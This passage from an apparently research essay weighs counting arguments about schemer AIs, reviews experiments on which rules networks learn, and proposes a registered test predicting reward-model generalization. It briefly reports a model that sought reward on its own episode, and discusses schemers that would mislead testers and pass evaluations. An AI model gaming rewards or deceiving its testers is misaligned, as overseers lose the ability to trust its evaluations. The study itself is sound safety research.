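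The results are also evidence against using program length to estimate simplicity. In Lovering and colleagues' number task, a program that checks whether the first and last numbers match is about as short as one that checks for a 2. But matching numbers were about a thousand times harder for the LSTM to detect, as measured by code length. A goal that is short to describe in words or code may therefore be hard for a network to learn, so Hubinger's comparison of goals gives little information without measurements from actual models.

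The evidence on whether each extra bit halves a solution's probability is mixed. Ahuja and colleagues' calculation used a prior of roughly this kind, and the grammar with the best total matched what their transformers learned on both training sets. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, some runs learned the hierarchical rule and others the linear one, despite identical training data and designs. If each extra bit halved the probability, a gap of 10 bits would make one rule about 1,000 times as likely as the other, and a set of 80 runs would almost never split. Either the two rules were within a few bits of each other for these networks, or training doesn't follow this pattern closely.

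The same split runs suggest that the path of training sometimes matters, as Hubinger's first account requires. Brown and Young's agents also kept values from an early goal after training on a later one. Hubinger cites grokking as evidence that the path does not matter, but some runs in Murty and colleagues' experiments never reached the hierarchical rule. The path may matter only when the competing rules are nearly tied.

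Hubinger thought a model was unlikely to care about the reward signal itself, but Anthropic's 2026 experiment with exploitable environments produced a model that appeared to seek only reward on the current episode. If schemers vastly outnumbered the alternatives in every relevant sense, one might have expected a schemer instead. A single training process is weak evidence, though, and a capable schemer would try to pass the tests used on this model.

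### Prospects for predicting a model's dispositions

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith is hopeful about a behavioral science of AI. Researchers can quickly and cheaply test an AI on an enormous number of safe inputs, and repeat the tests after every change to its training. Experiments on people are slower, more expensive, and subject to ethical limits. He suggests that so much data could support theories that predict how an AI will behave, much as "integrity" and "extraversion" help predict how people will behave.

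He thinks researchers may soon test AIs more thoroughly than anyone tests people in positions of trust, but says this might still not be enough to rely on an AI with dangerous options. The obstacles he lists include behavior that people can't evaluate, tasks that take too long to use in training, AIs that try to mislead their testers, and the difficulty of seeing how a model reasons. Two-rule experiments usually remove these conditions, because their designers choose tasks with answers they can check.

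*Counting arguments in AI safety* is more pessimistic. Its writer is very skeptical of anyone, optimist or pessimist, who claims to predict the motivations of future AIs with any certainty. He recommends studying the process that selects those motivations. The August 2026 study of feature strength attempts this, and its researchers hope such work could help build a science of how AI dispositions generalize. The cases they say still need study include mixed features in real data and reinforcement learning.

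Brown and Young's results are the best evidence so far that such predictions are possible for agents, at least in small mazes. The next step is to make predictions in advance for a system more like those developers deploy.

### A registered prediction test

Such a test could start with 15 features that developers want a reward model to follow, such as correctness, obeying the instruction or correcting a user's mistake, and 15 surface features, such as length, lists, jargon or a warm tone. Pairing each feature from the first group with each from the second gives 225 pairs. Researchers would write synthetic examples for each pair's four-cell grid, fine-tune one pretrained model as a classifier on both diagonals, and calculate a strength score for each feature.

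The researchers would then train reward models on comparisons in which the two features always go together, and test them on answers where the features conflict. They would use results from 25 pairs to work out how to convert a gap in strength into a probability. Before training on the other 200 pairs, they would publish, for each pair, the predicted probability that the reward model will follow the wanted feature. With ten seeds per pair, scoring these predictions would take 2,000 training runs.

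For each run, let *y* be 1 if the reward model follows the wanted feature and 0 if it doesn't. The predictions should beat a baseline that gives every pair the same probability, taken from the 25 practice pairs:

$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{\text{average of }(p-y)^2\text{ for the registered predictions}}{\text{average of }(p-y)^2\text{ for the baseline}}$$

Suppose the surface feature wins 80% of the time. The baseline always gives the wanted feature a 20% chance, so its average error is 0.16. If the registered predictions name the winner 92% of the time, with 92% confidence, their average error is about 0.074 and their skill is 54%. If their accuracy and confidence are both 82%, their skill is only 8%, and strength scores add little to knowing that surface features usually win. A second baseline could pick whichever answer is more predictable to the original language model, since that shortcut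 explained many of the GENIES reward models' choices.

The researchers should report skill separately for pairs with similar strengths, because the scores have failed on such pairs before. They should also include some datasets with three or more competing features. For a smaller set of pairs, they could train language models against the resulting reward models and register a second round of predictions about the language models' answers. If the predictions scored well on the reward models but poorly on the language models, that would mean optimization changes which feature the models rely on.

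Testing whether grammar results predict how reward models generalize would require many pretrained models. Researchers could take 24 models trained on the same amount of text but with different designs and data, measure how strongly each prefers grammatical rules to surface ones, and check whether this predicts how often reward models built from it follow the intended feature. Equal amounts of text matter because more pretraining could improve both scores even if they were otherwise unrelated. With 24 models, the researchers would probably detect a correlation of 0.5 but could easily miss one of 0.3. They should also check whether the grammar scores improve predictions that already use feature strength, since a developer who can measure the relevant features directly may not need the grammar results.
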